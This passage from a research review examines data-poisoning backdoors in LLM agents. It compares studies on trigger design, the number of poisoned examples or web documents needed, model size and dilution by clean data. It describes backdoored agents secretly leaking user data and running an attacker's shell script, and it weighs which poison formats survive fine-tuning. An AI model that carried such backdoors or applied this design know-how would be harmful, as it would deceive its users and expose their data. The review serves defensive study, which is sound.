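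Averages can hide damage to particular skills, though. On a test of social bias, the larger model scored 92 after clean fine-tuning and 85 after poisoned fine-tuning. The team had only one clean model of each size, so it couldn't tell whether the poison or chance caused the gap.

### Leaking data over several turns

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used far more poisoned data. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, as assistants for livestreamers, carers of people with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. Each trigger was one to five ordinary words from the assistant's field. When all the words appeared, the agent looked up what it had stored about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in a request that looked like a search.

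The experiment used 2,500 poisoned examples for each of 50 triggers, or 125,000 per field, plus an unspecified number of clean examples. The attack success rate was between 94 and 99 percent. The paper reports no smaller doses, so the experiment shows only that 125,000 poisoned examples were enough to teach 50 triggers.

The models lost less than 1 percent of their score on MT-Bench, but that benchmark tests conversation, not tool use. False triggers occurred in at most 1.2 percent of tests, but those tests used general questions, which seldom contain the vocabulary of livestreaming or dementia care. Questions from those fields with only some of the trigger words would have been a harder test.

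The attacker's server can reply with text that prompts the agent to ask the user for more details. The reply can also contain new trigger words, which set off the backdoor again on the next turn. The leak can therefore grow throughout a conversation, even though the poisoned data train the agent on a payload of only two tool calls.

Zhang and Pei estimated this growth instead of measuring it in whole conversations. They multiplied the ASR by the chance that the server's reply would reach the model, and assumed that each successful turn leaked two new facts. They estimate that the agent would leak about 7.8 of 10 personal details in five turns if the user cooperates fully, which they call an upper bound. The estimate drops to 2.6 if there is only a 50 percent chance on each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger persists. Their formula for less cooperative users doesn't quite match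 the first figure, because it gives between 5 and 6.5 details for full cooperation.

### Are coding agents harder to backdoor than chat models?

Syros and colleagues conclude that backdooring a coding agent takes a more complex attack than backdooring a chat model. They didn't attack a chat model, so the comparison relies on other studies. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned samples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages, whereas 600 poisoned trajectories gave the coding agents a backdoor that was unreliable in new repositories. But those 600 trajectories were enough on familiar tasks, and Syros and colleagues don't report a smaller number. The models and training recipes also differed, and the recipe alone can change the number of poisoned examples needed severalfold.

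In other agents, the amount of poisoned data needed doesn't depend simply on whether the model chats or acts. Boisvert and colleagues used 100 poisoned trajectories to train a customer-service agent to leak data, close to the number for GPT-3.5-turbo. *SilentCall* needed at least 750 examples even though its conversations were short, so long coding tasks can't be the only reason for high counts.

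The added complexity may not be specific to coding agents either. A reasoning model used only for chat might also need matching reasoning in its poisoned examples, and small models can lose skill even when fine-tuned on clean data. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the attacker had to do more than add malicious commands to the training data for a reasoning model to stay useful and carry out the payload in unfamiliar projects.

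A direct test would be to train copies of one reasoning model with the same trigger and the same range of numbers of poisoned examples, teaching some copies to write a particular sentence and others to make a particular tool call. If the copies learning the tool call needed more poisoned examples, the difference would come from the action itself.

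## How much poisoned web text does it take to backdoor an agent from pretraining?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker either contributed to an agent's fine-tuning data or trained and published the whole model. Someone who poisons pretraining data has much less control. They put text on the web, hope a developer collects it, and don't know how that developer will turn the model into an agent.

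Hu and colleagues were the first to test from start to finish whether such an attacker could make an agent take a harmful action. Their best backdoor used about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 percent of the training text, and worked about half the time on a single attempt. A weaker version of the attack with 2,500 documents left only a trace of the backdoor.

### From web text to a command-line agent

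The team trained models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages, with the poisoned documents scattered randomly through it. The results below are for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The attack was weaker in the two smaller models.

Each model then went through three stages of further training, all on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples taught it to answer requests, including requests for shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer). Preference training on 9,369 pairs of responses raised the probability of the safer response in each pair relative to the other. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

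The payload was one shell command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the one fixed command the model has to learn can do almost anything.

### Transcripts and stated rules

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Some were invented chats in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. This design comes from *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which used invented chats to teach models to write gibberish, repeat private prompts, answer harmful questions and favour certain products. Both studies formatted the invented chats differently from those in the later clean training, because a real attacker wouldn't know which format the developer would choose.

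The other documents were ordinary technical prose with no conversation, such as a note about a software update, and they stated that the trigger calls for the payload. Hu and colleagues adapted this idea from work that used invented documents to change a model's factual knowledge. They argue that these documents would be harder to filter out than transcripts.

They tried each design with two triggers. One was a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker must plant it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a log or a message. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. A user at that company could supply this trigger by asking for help with their own files, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after training.

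For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 test prompts on topics that didn't appear in the poison and sampled 32 responses to each. A response counted as a success if it contained the payload. The team didn't run the commands, but another language model judged that at least 93 percent of those from the stated-rule models would have worked as written.

### Results at 0.1 percent

These are averages over three training runs, measured after all the clean training.

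| Poisoned documents | Trigger | Pass@32 | Single responses with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rules | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Stated rules | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Transcripts | File path | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Transcripts | Rare string | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The single-response rate is the better comparison with the fine-tuning attacks, because most of them count one attempt per test. By that measure, the best pretraining backdoor is less reliable than the coding-agent backdoors of Syros and colleagues, which worked at least 84 percent of the time in unfamiliar repositories at the larger dose. But the attacker in that study also controlled the fine-tuning.

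The rare-string results varied a lot between runs. With stated rules, the single-response rate ranged from 0.2 to 4.0 percent. For the file path, it ranged from 37 to 62 percent.

The tests for the two triggers used different kinds of requests, so the gap in results doesn't establish that models learn an ordinary-looking trigger more easily than a strange one. The file-path prompts were requests for help setting up software, and one published example includes an instruction to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a script is a sensible response to such requests. The rare-string prompts were for unrelated jobs, such as checking when files last changed, and the team had removed any requests to download or install something. The payload was therefore much more out of place in the rare-string tests, which could explain a large part of the gap.

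The control tests were also weaker for the file path. For the rare string, the team replaced only the trigger with a harmless identifier, and the payload almost disappeared. For the file path, they report that the agents never produced the payload on 300 ordinary command-line requests, but they describe no test that kept the setup requests and changed only the company's name. The agents may have learned to run the attacker's script in response to many kinds of setup request, which would make the false-trigger rate in real use higher than the published figures suggest.

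The poison caused the behaviour, because models that went through the same training without it did not produce the payload on any prompt. It also did not visibly damage ordinary skills. The poisoned agents wrote exactly the reference command on 11.5 percent of test tasks, compared with 11.9 percent for the clean agent. These figures understate what the agents could do, because tasks often have more than one correct command, but the agents were still basic by 2026 standards.

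### What happened at each stage

| Documents and trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rules, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Stated rules, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Transcripts, file path | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Transcripts, rare string | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

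All figures are Pass@32. Surprisingly, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model hasn't learned the chat format used in the tests. Fine-tuning trains it to answer requests with shell commands, and the payload is a shell command.

Testing the pretrained model was therefore a poor way to predict how the finished agent would behave. In the three runs with stated rules and the file path, Pass@32 ranged from 1.3 to 85 percent after pretraining, but was between 84 and 98 percent after fine-tuning.

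The last two stages changed little, but they were short. On the 4-billion-parameter model, preference training took 25 minutes and reinforcement learning took 9 hours, compared with four and a half days for pretraining. Commercial developers train their agents on far more than the 200 practice tasks used here, so these stages are a fairly mild test of whether a backdoor survives further training.

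### How many documents is 0.1 percent?

Hu and colleagues set their doses as a share of tokens. Since 2,500 documents made up 0.0005 percent, a dose of 0.1 percent comes to about 500,000 documents, or 100 million tokens. They wrote the stated rules by combining 10,000 topics with 50 writing styles, which also gives 500,000 documents.

The transcripts came in only 20 styles. If the team wrote one transcript for each combination of topic and style, there were about 200,000 of them, each longer than a stated-rule document. The two designs would then have had the same number of tokens, but the stated-rule design would have had more documents, in more varied forms. Either difference could account for some of the stated rules' advantage.

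The team also tried smaller doses of stated rules, with the rare string as the trigger. Each row below is a single training run.

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Pass@32 | Single responses with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

With 2,500 documents, the payload appeared on about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and in roughly 22 of 32,000 responses. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the model probably learned something from the poison. But at that rate, an agent would run the attacker's command only once, on average, for about every 1,400 times it encountered the trigger. That might still be worthwhile against an agent with millions of users, but it is too low to count as a working backdoor in the sense that the fine-tuning studies use.

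The 2,500-document run did slightly better than the 50,000-document run, which the team attributes to noise. In another single run with 50,000 poisoned documents, a smaller model trained on less clean text reached a Pass@32 of 20.8 percent. The 0.8 percent in the table may therefore be low partly by chance.

The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't establish how much poison the strongest attack needs. For stated rules with the file-path trigger, the team trained the 4-billion-parameter model on either about 500,000 poisoned documents or 250, and 250 had no effect. The number needed for a reliable backdoor could lie anywhere between the two.

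### Why 250 documents were enough for gibberish

Souly and colleagues' 250 long documents reliably made models write gibberish, while Hu and colleagues' 2,500 short ones produced almost no malicious commands, even though the two sets had nearly as many tokens in total. Dilution by clean text can't explain the difference, because Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on more than twice as much clean text as Hu and colleagues used.

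Only the agents went through later training, but that can't explain the whole difference, because a gibberish backdoor can survive it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also pretrained on 100 billion tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Their gibberish backdoor clearly survived at a poison rate of 0.001 percent, or about 1 million tokens. The agents trained on 50,000 stated-rule documents received ten times as many poisoned tokens but produced the payload on less than 1 percent of prompts.

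The behaviour itself probably matters more. The agent has to write a malicious command containing the attacker's exact address, in place of a sensible answer that its fine-tuning taught it to give. Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw something similar with their backdoor for answering harmful questions, which did not measurably survive safety training even at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent. There too, the later training taught the model to respond differently in the same situation.

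The trigger's position made little difference. When Hu and colleagues moved the rare string from a block of background text into the request itself, Pass@32 after all the training was 12.5 percent instead of 10.5.

### Do stated rules act as beliefs?

Hu and colleagues suggest, but don't directly test, that the model may learn different things from the two kinds of document. It learns from transcripts to give a certain response in a conversation, and thousands of clean conversations can overwrite that habit. When a document states a rule, the model instead learns a fact about what a situation requires. Clean training on shell use never contradicts that fact, so the agent can still act on it.

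The best support comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned models on synthetic documents containing false claims, such as the wrong oven temperature for baking cakes. The models used these claims when estimating related quantities and often kept asserting them when another model argued against them. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were more fragile. A rule about which script a company's servers need doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so it might last. However, the tests challenged the models only with arguments and didn't measure whether the claims would survive further training.

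Other experiments cast some doubt on the idea. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained a chat model on examples of refusing to give medical advice, along with statements that it should give advice about certain parts of the body. The statements had a consistent but tiny effect, equivalent to raising the chance of giving advice from 1% to 3%. The agents were similarly trained on a rule and then on examples of doing something else, but the rule appeared in up to 500,000 documents, while Meinke and Evans used 200 phrasings of each statement.

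Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents describing how AI systems behave to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, at about 1 percent of tokens. They tested the model by asking it to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in invented scenarios. Documents about well-behaved AI cut unsafe choices from 45 to 9 percent, and much of this effect lasted through later training. Documents about badly behaved AI raised unsafe choices only to 51 percent, and after later training that model made fewer unsafe choices than one trained without the extra documents.

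Poison written as prose doesn't always last longer than poison written as dialogue, either. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 percent of pretraining tokens with text that favoured one company over a rival. They wrote the same questions and answers with chat labels, with simple "Q" and "A" labels, and with no labels. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, each version raised the preference for the favoured company by 18 to 19 percentage points after pretraining. After clean fine-tuning, about 2 points of that increase remained with the two labelled versions and none with the unlabelled one. Removing the conversational format therefore isn't enough to make poison last. If Hu and colleagues are right, it is the explicit rule that helps poison survive fine-tuning.

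A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve beliefs, is that the model may just have learned that the payload tends to follow the trigger. The two repeatedly appear close together in the stated-rule documents, across many kinds of technical text. The backdoor worked as well on new file paths as on those in the poison, but all the paths contained the same company name, so a simple association would also produce this result.

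A better test would split the rule between documents. Researchers could write in some documents that a certain kind of server belongs to a project, and in others that the project's servers need a particular script. If an agent then ran the script on that kind of server, it would have combined the two facts, and its behavior would be hard to explain as a learned association between two strings.

### Getting the text into the training data

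All these experiments assume that the poisoned documents reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments posted on web pages would do so. They replaced existing comments with their own text in saved copies of pages, without posting anything on live sites, then ran the pages through the public tools that prepare one open training set.

Only 3.4 percent of the sampled pages had comments. The text-extraction tool kept about 72 percent of the planted comments, and the later filters kept 5.5 percent of those. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13 percent chance that trying to plant a comment on a random page gets it into the training data.

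| Documents wanted in the training data | Random pages to attempt |
|---|---|
| 250 | about 190,000 |
| 2,500 | about 1.9 million |
| 500,000 | about 385 million |

Graf and colleagues consider it realistic for someone with automated tools to plant 250 documents. Planting 500,000 would take 2,000 times the effort. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 13 million attempts instead of 385 million. However, the planted comments averaged under 40 words, much shorter than the poisoned documents in the agent experiments, so matching those documents' total token count would take several times as many comments.

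In 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1 percent of pretraining data, because they calculated that editing Wikipedia could give an attacker control of up to 0.27 percent of one training set. Their figure depended on Wikipedia making up 4.3 percent of that set. In the newer set that Graf and colleagues studied, Wikipedia makes up 0.067 percent of documents, so even an attacker who controlled all of it would control less than 0.1 percent.

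### One command in one turn

The agents that Hu and colleagues tested didn't really have to act as agents. In the reinforcement-learning stage, each task lasted one turn. In the attack tests, the team searched for the payload in a single response of at most 256 tokens, so the model never had to read the result of its malicious command and decide what to do next.

The study therefore provides no evidence on whether pretraining poison can redirect a whole trajectory. The team leaves open whether a backdoor would be as persistent if the agent had to adapt its commands to the computer it was running on. Some attackers wouldn't need that, because the downloaded script can carry out a long series of harmful steps without further output from the model.

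The closest evidence on whether an attacker could change an agent's goal, such as which brand it shops for, comes from the experiments on product preferences. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that a bias taught with 0.1 percent poison survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while in Graf and colleagues' largest model most of the bias disappeared during fine-tuning. Neither attack used a trigger. Both teams measured only which of two sentences the model assigned a higher probability, so it isn't known whether such a bias would change what a shopping agent searches for or buys.

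## Does success depend on the size of the model?

In most experiments that compared sizes, larger agents were about as easy to backdoor as smaller ones, or easier. The largest agent tested had 32 billion parameters, and most of the useful comparisons involved models with fewer than 10 billion.

Fine-tuning experiments show that attackers can backdoor agents with up to 32 billion parameters. Several experiments also found that larger models reach a higher ASR with the same amount of poison, mainly among small models. The claim that larger agents need fewer poisoned examples requires separate evidence, and the best evidence for it comes from a single pair of models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

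### The problem with results near 100 percent

Boisvert and colleagues trained customer-service agents of four sizes, all from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 200 poisoned trajectories each.

| Parameters | ASR | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 47% | 33% |
| 7 billion | 99.7% | 35% |
| 14 billion | 99.7% | 41% |
| 32 billion | 99.7% | 52% |

With 200 poisoned trajectories, the backdoor failed about once in 300 tests on each of the three larger models. So 200 trajectories are enough to backdoor a 32-billion-parameter agent, but it isn't clear whether that agent needs fewer than the 7-billion-parameter one. The 7-billion-parameter model's threshold was between 80 and 100, about half of the 200 used. The largest model might need 20 or 150, because its attack success rate at 200 would be close to 100 percent in either case.

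To find out, researchers would have to train models of every size at doses near the threshold, such as 40, 60, 80 and 100 trajectories. Boisvert and colleagues report doses this low only for the 7-billion-parameter model.

*BadAgent* has the same problem. At the highest dose, Wang and colleagues measured ASRs of 85 to 100 percent on models with 6, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The smallest model belongs to a different family, so the fairest comparison is between the other two. Across six combinations of task and training method, the 13-billion-parameter model had a higher ASR than the 7-billion-parameter model in three, a lower one in two and the same in one. Each difference amounts to about one test. The team varied the dose only on the 6-billion-parameter model.

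The two models in *SilentCall*, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were also both close to 100 percent in the main tests.

Size may matter among smaller models, since backdooring with LoRA worked for Wang and colleagues but not on the 1- to 4-billion-parameter models in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. The two studies used models from different families, though, so size may not be the reason.

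### The same agents on unfamiliar tasks

A harder test can lower success rates enough to compare models. Boisvert and colleagues tested their 3- and 7-billion-parameter agents, which had learned the backdoor on retail customer service tasks, on airline customer service. The counts below assume that the team calculated the higher doses the same way as the 200-trajectory dose.

| Poisoned trajectories | Shop, 3 billion | Shop, 7 billion | Airline, 3 billion | Airline, 7 billion |
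|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 47% | 99.7% | 1% | 82% |
| About 1,000 | 99.7% | 100% | 37% | 91% |
| About 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 98% |

With 2,000 poisoned trajectories, both agents leaked the customer's data in every shop test. On airline tasks, the smaller agent leaked it in 55 percent of tests and the larger one in 98 percent. The backdoor carried over to new tasks much better in the larger agent, a difference that did not appear in the shop results.

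In the shop results, the smaller model also needed at least twice as many poisoned trajectories as the larger one to pass an ASR of 90 percent. The larger model passed that level somewhere between 80 and 100 trajectories, and the smaller one between 200 and 1,000. The gap is large, but each figure seems to come from a single trained model, so the exact ratio could change with another run.

The coding agents tested by Syros and colleagues show a less clear pattern. With about 600 poisoned trajectories, the average ASR across the three payloads in unfamiliar repositories was 47 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and 55 percent for the 9-billion-parameter model. These rates were far enough below 100 percent for an effect of size to be visible. The larger model did better on two payloads but worse on deleting files. With about 1,200 trajectories, the averages were 90 and 89 percent, respectively.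 Syros and colleagues conclude that size gave no consistent improvement.

In two harder tests, the attack did succeed more often on the larger coding model than on the smaller one. The ASR was 26 points higher in the Codex harness and 32 points higher when the trigger also required a particular tool to be available.

But the larger model was also slightly less selective. In tests of that tool-dependent backdoor, it carried out the payload in 1 to 5 percent of runs without the trigger, while the smaller model never did. A higher ASR can partly reflect a greater general tendency to carry out the payload, so comparisons across sizes should include the false-trigger rate. Here, false triggers are far too rare to explain the 32-point gap.

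### Size in the pretraining experiments

Hu and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison of model sizes because they trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same amount of poisoned data and the same training settings. The results below are for documents that stated the rule, measured after all the clean training. Each row gives the average of three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

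| Trigger | Parameters | Pass@32 | Single responses with the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
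| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

For both triggers, average success rises with each increase in model size. With the file path, even the worst run of the largest model beat the best run of the middle one. But with both triggers, the best run of the smallest model beat the worst run of the middle one, and with the rare string, the best run of the middle model easily beat the worst run of the largest. If the team had trained only one model of each size, they could have ranked the sizes in the wrong order.

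Pass@32 also understates the difference between model sizes. With the file path, it less than doubled from the middle model to the largest, while the share of single responses containing the payload rose almost fivefold. Pass@32 is already 92.7 percent for the largest model and can't rise much further, so a test of still larger models would need to use the single-response rate.

In the table, average success rises with model size. Hu and colleagues write that this happens in every configuration they tested, but it doesn't hold for every set of runs. When they used transcripts with the rare string, the payload almost never appeared at any size, and with 250 documents the result was zero for all three models, so neither set of runs can show a trend.

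Because all three models trained on the same amount of text, the smaller ones also had more text for their size. The smallest trained on about 167 tokens per parameter, the middle one on about 59 and the largest on about 25. Learning the clean text may have left a small model with less capacity for a rare rule. This comparison changes only model size, whereas developers usually train bigger models on more text.

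The team also ran experiments in which the amount of training text grew with the model, at about 25 tokens per parameter. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, Pass@32 was 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run. The middle one is strange because it is higher than in all three runs where a model of the same size was trained on ten times as many poisoned documents. Having less of the clean text may have helped, or the result may be due to chance. Either way, these results don't show that larger models need fewer poisoned documents.

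Training settings could also matter. Hu and colleagues used the same learning rates for every size, and a rate that suits a 4-billion-parameter model may not suit a 0.6-billion-parameter one as well. A fairer test would tune the settings for each size on clean data before adding any poison.

### Why larger models might be easier to backdoor

The customer-service results give little support to the idea that the attack works better on larger models because they are better agents, which might reach the trigger more often or make fewer mistakes in carrying out the payload. With 200 poisoned trajectories, the 3-billion-parameter agent completed 33 percent of ordinary shop tasks and the 7-billion-parameter agent completed 35 percent, yet their ASRs were 47 and 99.7 percent. On the airline tasks, both agents completed between 12 and 17 percent at every dose, and the larger one still leaked data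 far more often.

Missing the trigger doesn't seem to explain the smaller agent's failure either. The published margins of error fit about 100 runs for each airline ASR but 150 for each task success rate, so the ASR probably excludes runs in which the agent didn't get as far as the trigger.

Mistakes in writing the payload explain only a little. The only clear case is the smaller coding agent at the lower dose, which tried to leak the user's commands in 41 percent of runs but succeeded in 33 percent.

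**Larger models may learn more from the same examples.** This explanation fits the customer-service results best. The smaller agent needed more demonstrations to learn the rule in the shop, and even after mastering it there, the agent often failed to apply it to airline customers. The explanation could also help account for why the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues took about 250 documents at every model size.

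In the pretraining experiments, Hu and colleagues found that each model produced the payload at almost the same rate on new file paths as on paths that had appeared in the poison. On the familiar paths, the payload appeared in 0.6, 10.6 and 50.0 percent of responses, from the smallest model to the largest. If the smaller models had memorised individual paths without learning the general pattern, they would have done better on the familiar ones. They seem to have learned a weaker link between the company's name and the command.

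Hu and colleagues suggest instead that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through later training. This can't account for the gap between the two customer-service agents, because the team tested them straight after the poisoned fine-tuning. It might matter in the pretraining experiments, but most of the gap was already there after the first stage of clean training. From then until the end, Pass@32 with the file path went from 14 to 13 percent in the smallest model, from 56 to 52 percent in the middle one and from 92 to 93 percent in the largest.

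Better retention could still have helped the larger models during that first stage. The tests can't show whether it did, because the models hadn't learned the chat format by the end of pretraining. Researchers could instead test each model before and after the clean fine-tuning by having it continue a technical document that contains the trigger, a format it learned in pretraining. If models of all sizes were equally likely to write the payload before fine-tuning and only the small ones lost that tendency afterward, that would support Hu and colleagues' explanation.

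### The trend in chat models

The broadest comparison of model sizes used chat models. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them poisoned. One type of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, another to criticise a politician, and a third to write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year. Only the third type taught a backdoor, because the others had no trigger.

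The team scored each model before and after training, then estimated how the change in score varied with the logarithm of the model's size, allowing for differences between model families and doses. Larger models changed more with all three types of poison. The trend was clear for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but less clear for the backdoor (p = 0.129), where *p* is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. If the team used natural logarithms, a model ten times larger would score about 0.06 higher on the backdoor, on a scale from −1 to 1.

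The scores also combine willingness with ability. A model scores higher on the backdoor test if its insecure code is otherwise good, and on the harmful requests if its answers are specific and convincing. Some of the trend may therefore reflect the larger models' greater skill rather than a greater tendency to learn from poisoned data.

In Gemma 2, one of Google's model families, the larger versions instead learned less harmful behaviour and less political bias than the smaller ones. For the backdoor, the direction of the trend was unclear. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to copy a larger one, may explain Gemma 2's results. They also note that the 2-billion-parameter version was unusually vulnerable for its size, so the larger versions may not have been especially resistant. When they excluded Gemma 2, the trend for the backdoor became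 statistically significant in all but the first of five training passes. But they singled out this family after seeing the results, so the trend without it deserves less weight.

Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall trend. Larger models may learn more from each example, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. Only the first explanation fits easily with an agent that learns to buy one brand, because safety training doesn't normally teach an agent to avoid that brand.

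Earlier results were mixed too. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) used 100 poisoned examples to make models misclassify text. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the one with 770 million, and larger models reached the same error rate in fewer training steps. But as Bowen and colleagues point out, the models with 3 and 11 billion parameters both had error rates near 100 percent, and in a second experiment, meant to make the models' output useless, the largest model was the least affected.

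Hu and colleagues expect much larger frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but the models they tested differ in size by less than a factor of seven. The chat results also show that a trend across many models can reverse within one family. Among fine-tuned agents, every comparison that includes a model with more than 9 billion parameters has success rates close to the maximum, so any effect of size would be hard to see. There is no evidence yet on whether the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor an agent falls, stays the same or rises above that size.

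## Does more clean data in the same training set dilute the backdoor?

Adding clean data has done little to stop agents from learning a backdoor, at least over the narrow range researchers have tested. In the best experiment on this question, from *SilentCall*, making the clean set four times larger gave no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. In models that aren't agents, some clean data has even made a backdoor stronger.

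To test dilution, researchers have to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed, add clean ones and see whether the ASR falls. Many experiments instead lower the poison rate by using fewer poisoned examples with the same clean data. When Hu and colleagues lowered the share of poisoned text in pretraining, for example, they also used fewer poisoned documents, so either the lower share or the lower count could explain why the attack weakened. The repeat of *BadAgent* in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* has the same problem, because only the poisoned set changed size.

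### Agents trained on the same poison and more clean data

*SilentCall* varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately, using between 795 and 3,181 clean conversations. Whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples. The same runs showed no steady trend when sorted by poison rate.

A fourfold change in clean data is small, though. Every successful run had at least 750 poisoned examples and at most 3,181 clean ones, so poison made up at least 19 percent of the training data. Someone who slips examples into another developer's data would usually control a much smaller share. In their chat-model experiments, Souly and colleagues diluted the poison a hundredfold, and the ASR barely changed.

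Yang and colleagues kept 50 poisoned shopping trajectories and diluted them with a different kind of data, adding about 3,800 general conversations to the agent data.

| | Agent data only | With general conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned trajectories | 50 | 50 |
| Poison rate | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| ASR, trigger in request | 100% | 99% |
| ASR, trigger in observation | 78% | 64% |
| Ordinary shopping score, request version | 61 | 44 |
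| Ordinary shopping score, observation version | 65 | 44 |

The team concludes that the larger and more varied training set barely affected the attack. That is clearly true for triggers in the request. For triggers in an observation, the ASR fell by 14 points, more than chance would usually produce in 100 tests. But each figure comes from one trained agent, and training a second agent on the same data might have changed the result by as much.

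The drop may not be due to dilution either. The conversations made the agents worse at shopping in general (last two rows), and an agent that shops badly may also be bad at picking out the favoured brand. The baseline may have changed too. Unpoisoned agents trained only on agent data already met the test's definition of success 7 to 9 percent of the time, while the paper's only figure for the unpoisoned agent trained with conversations is zero. If that figure covers the observation test, the increase caused by the poison shrank only from about 70 percentage points to 64.

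Adding the conversations also didn't change the shopping data, so poisoned trajectories still made up an eighth of it. If an agent learns to shop mainly from shopping trajectories, the brand would have been just as common as before in the data it mainly learned from.

### Comparing customer service with web navigation

Boisvert and colleagues used very different amounts of clean data in their two settings, which allows a rough comparison, though they didn't dilute a fixed amount of poison.

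| | Customer service | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | about 4,000 | about 45,000 |
| Smallest poison count with any success | 80 | 225 |
| Expected if the required count were constant | 80 | 80 |
| Expected if the required rate were constant | 80 | 900 |

The web agent had about 11 times as much clean data and needed about 2.8 times as much poison, so neither simple rule fits. Suppose instead that the required count grows as a power of the amount of clean data. The exponent is then

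ln(225/80) / ln(45,000/4,000) ≈ 0.43

An exponent of 0 would mean that the backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned examples however much clean data there is, and an exponent of 1 would mean that it needs a constant fraction of the training set. At 0.43, ten times as much clean data would raise the required number of poisoned examples about 2.7 times.

This estimate is very uncertain. In customer service, 40 poisoned trajectories failed and 80 barely worked, so the true minimum could be anywhere between them. If it was just above 40, the exponent would be about 0.7. The exponent is also uncertain if we use the count needed for an attack success rate above 90 percent, because the gaps between the tested doses allow any value from about 0.3 to 0.7.

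The difference is even smaller when measured in exposures, the number of times a model saw a poisoned example during training, and the requirement hardly grew. The customer-service agent was trained for five passes over its data, so 80 trajectories gave 400 exposures. The web agent was trained for two passes, so 225 samples gave 450.

The near-match could be a coincidence, and we can't infer a scaling law from these two settings, because the agents also had different tasks, triggers and kinds of training example. The choice of trigger alone can change the ASR enormously, so it could easily hide or imitate an effect of clean data.

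### Clean examples that show when not to act

A poisoned example trains a model to carry out the payload when the trigger is present. If the training data has no similar examples without the trigger, the model may link the payload to something else the poisoned examples have in common. An agent might then leak data whenever a tool returns a result, which would soon expose the backdoor.

Syros and colleagues expected this problem in their coding agents, so they gave each poisoned trajectory a matching clean copy. The agents rarely misfired, but the experiments included no agents trained without the clean copies, so it isn't clear how much the copies helped.

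In *SilentCall*, the clean data also kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger. If poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, the agent would make the malicious call without the trigger too. A larger clean set therefore lets the attacker use more poisoned conversations without exposing the backdoor. The attack needs at least 750 of them, which is barely under the limit when there are 795 clean conversations. Increasing the clean set to 3,181 raises that limit about fourfold.

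The limit probably varies between agents, since most of the models in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* misfired even with equal numbers of poisoned and clean trajectories.

### When clean data makes a backdoor appear

Clean data can make an existing backdoor selective, and it can also activate poison that has almost no effect alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reported this second effect in *Homeopathic Learning*, but they didn't test agents.

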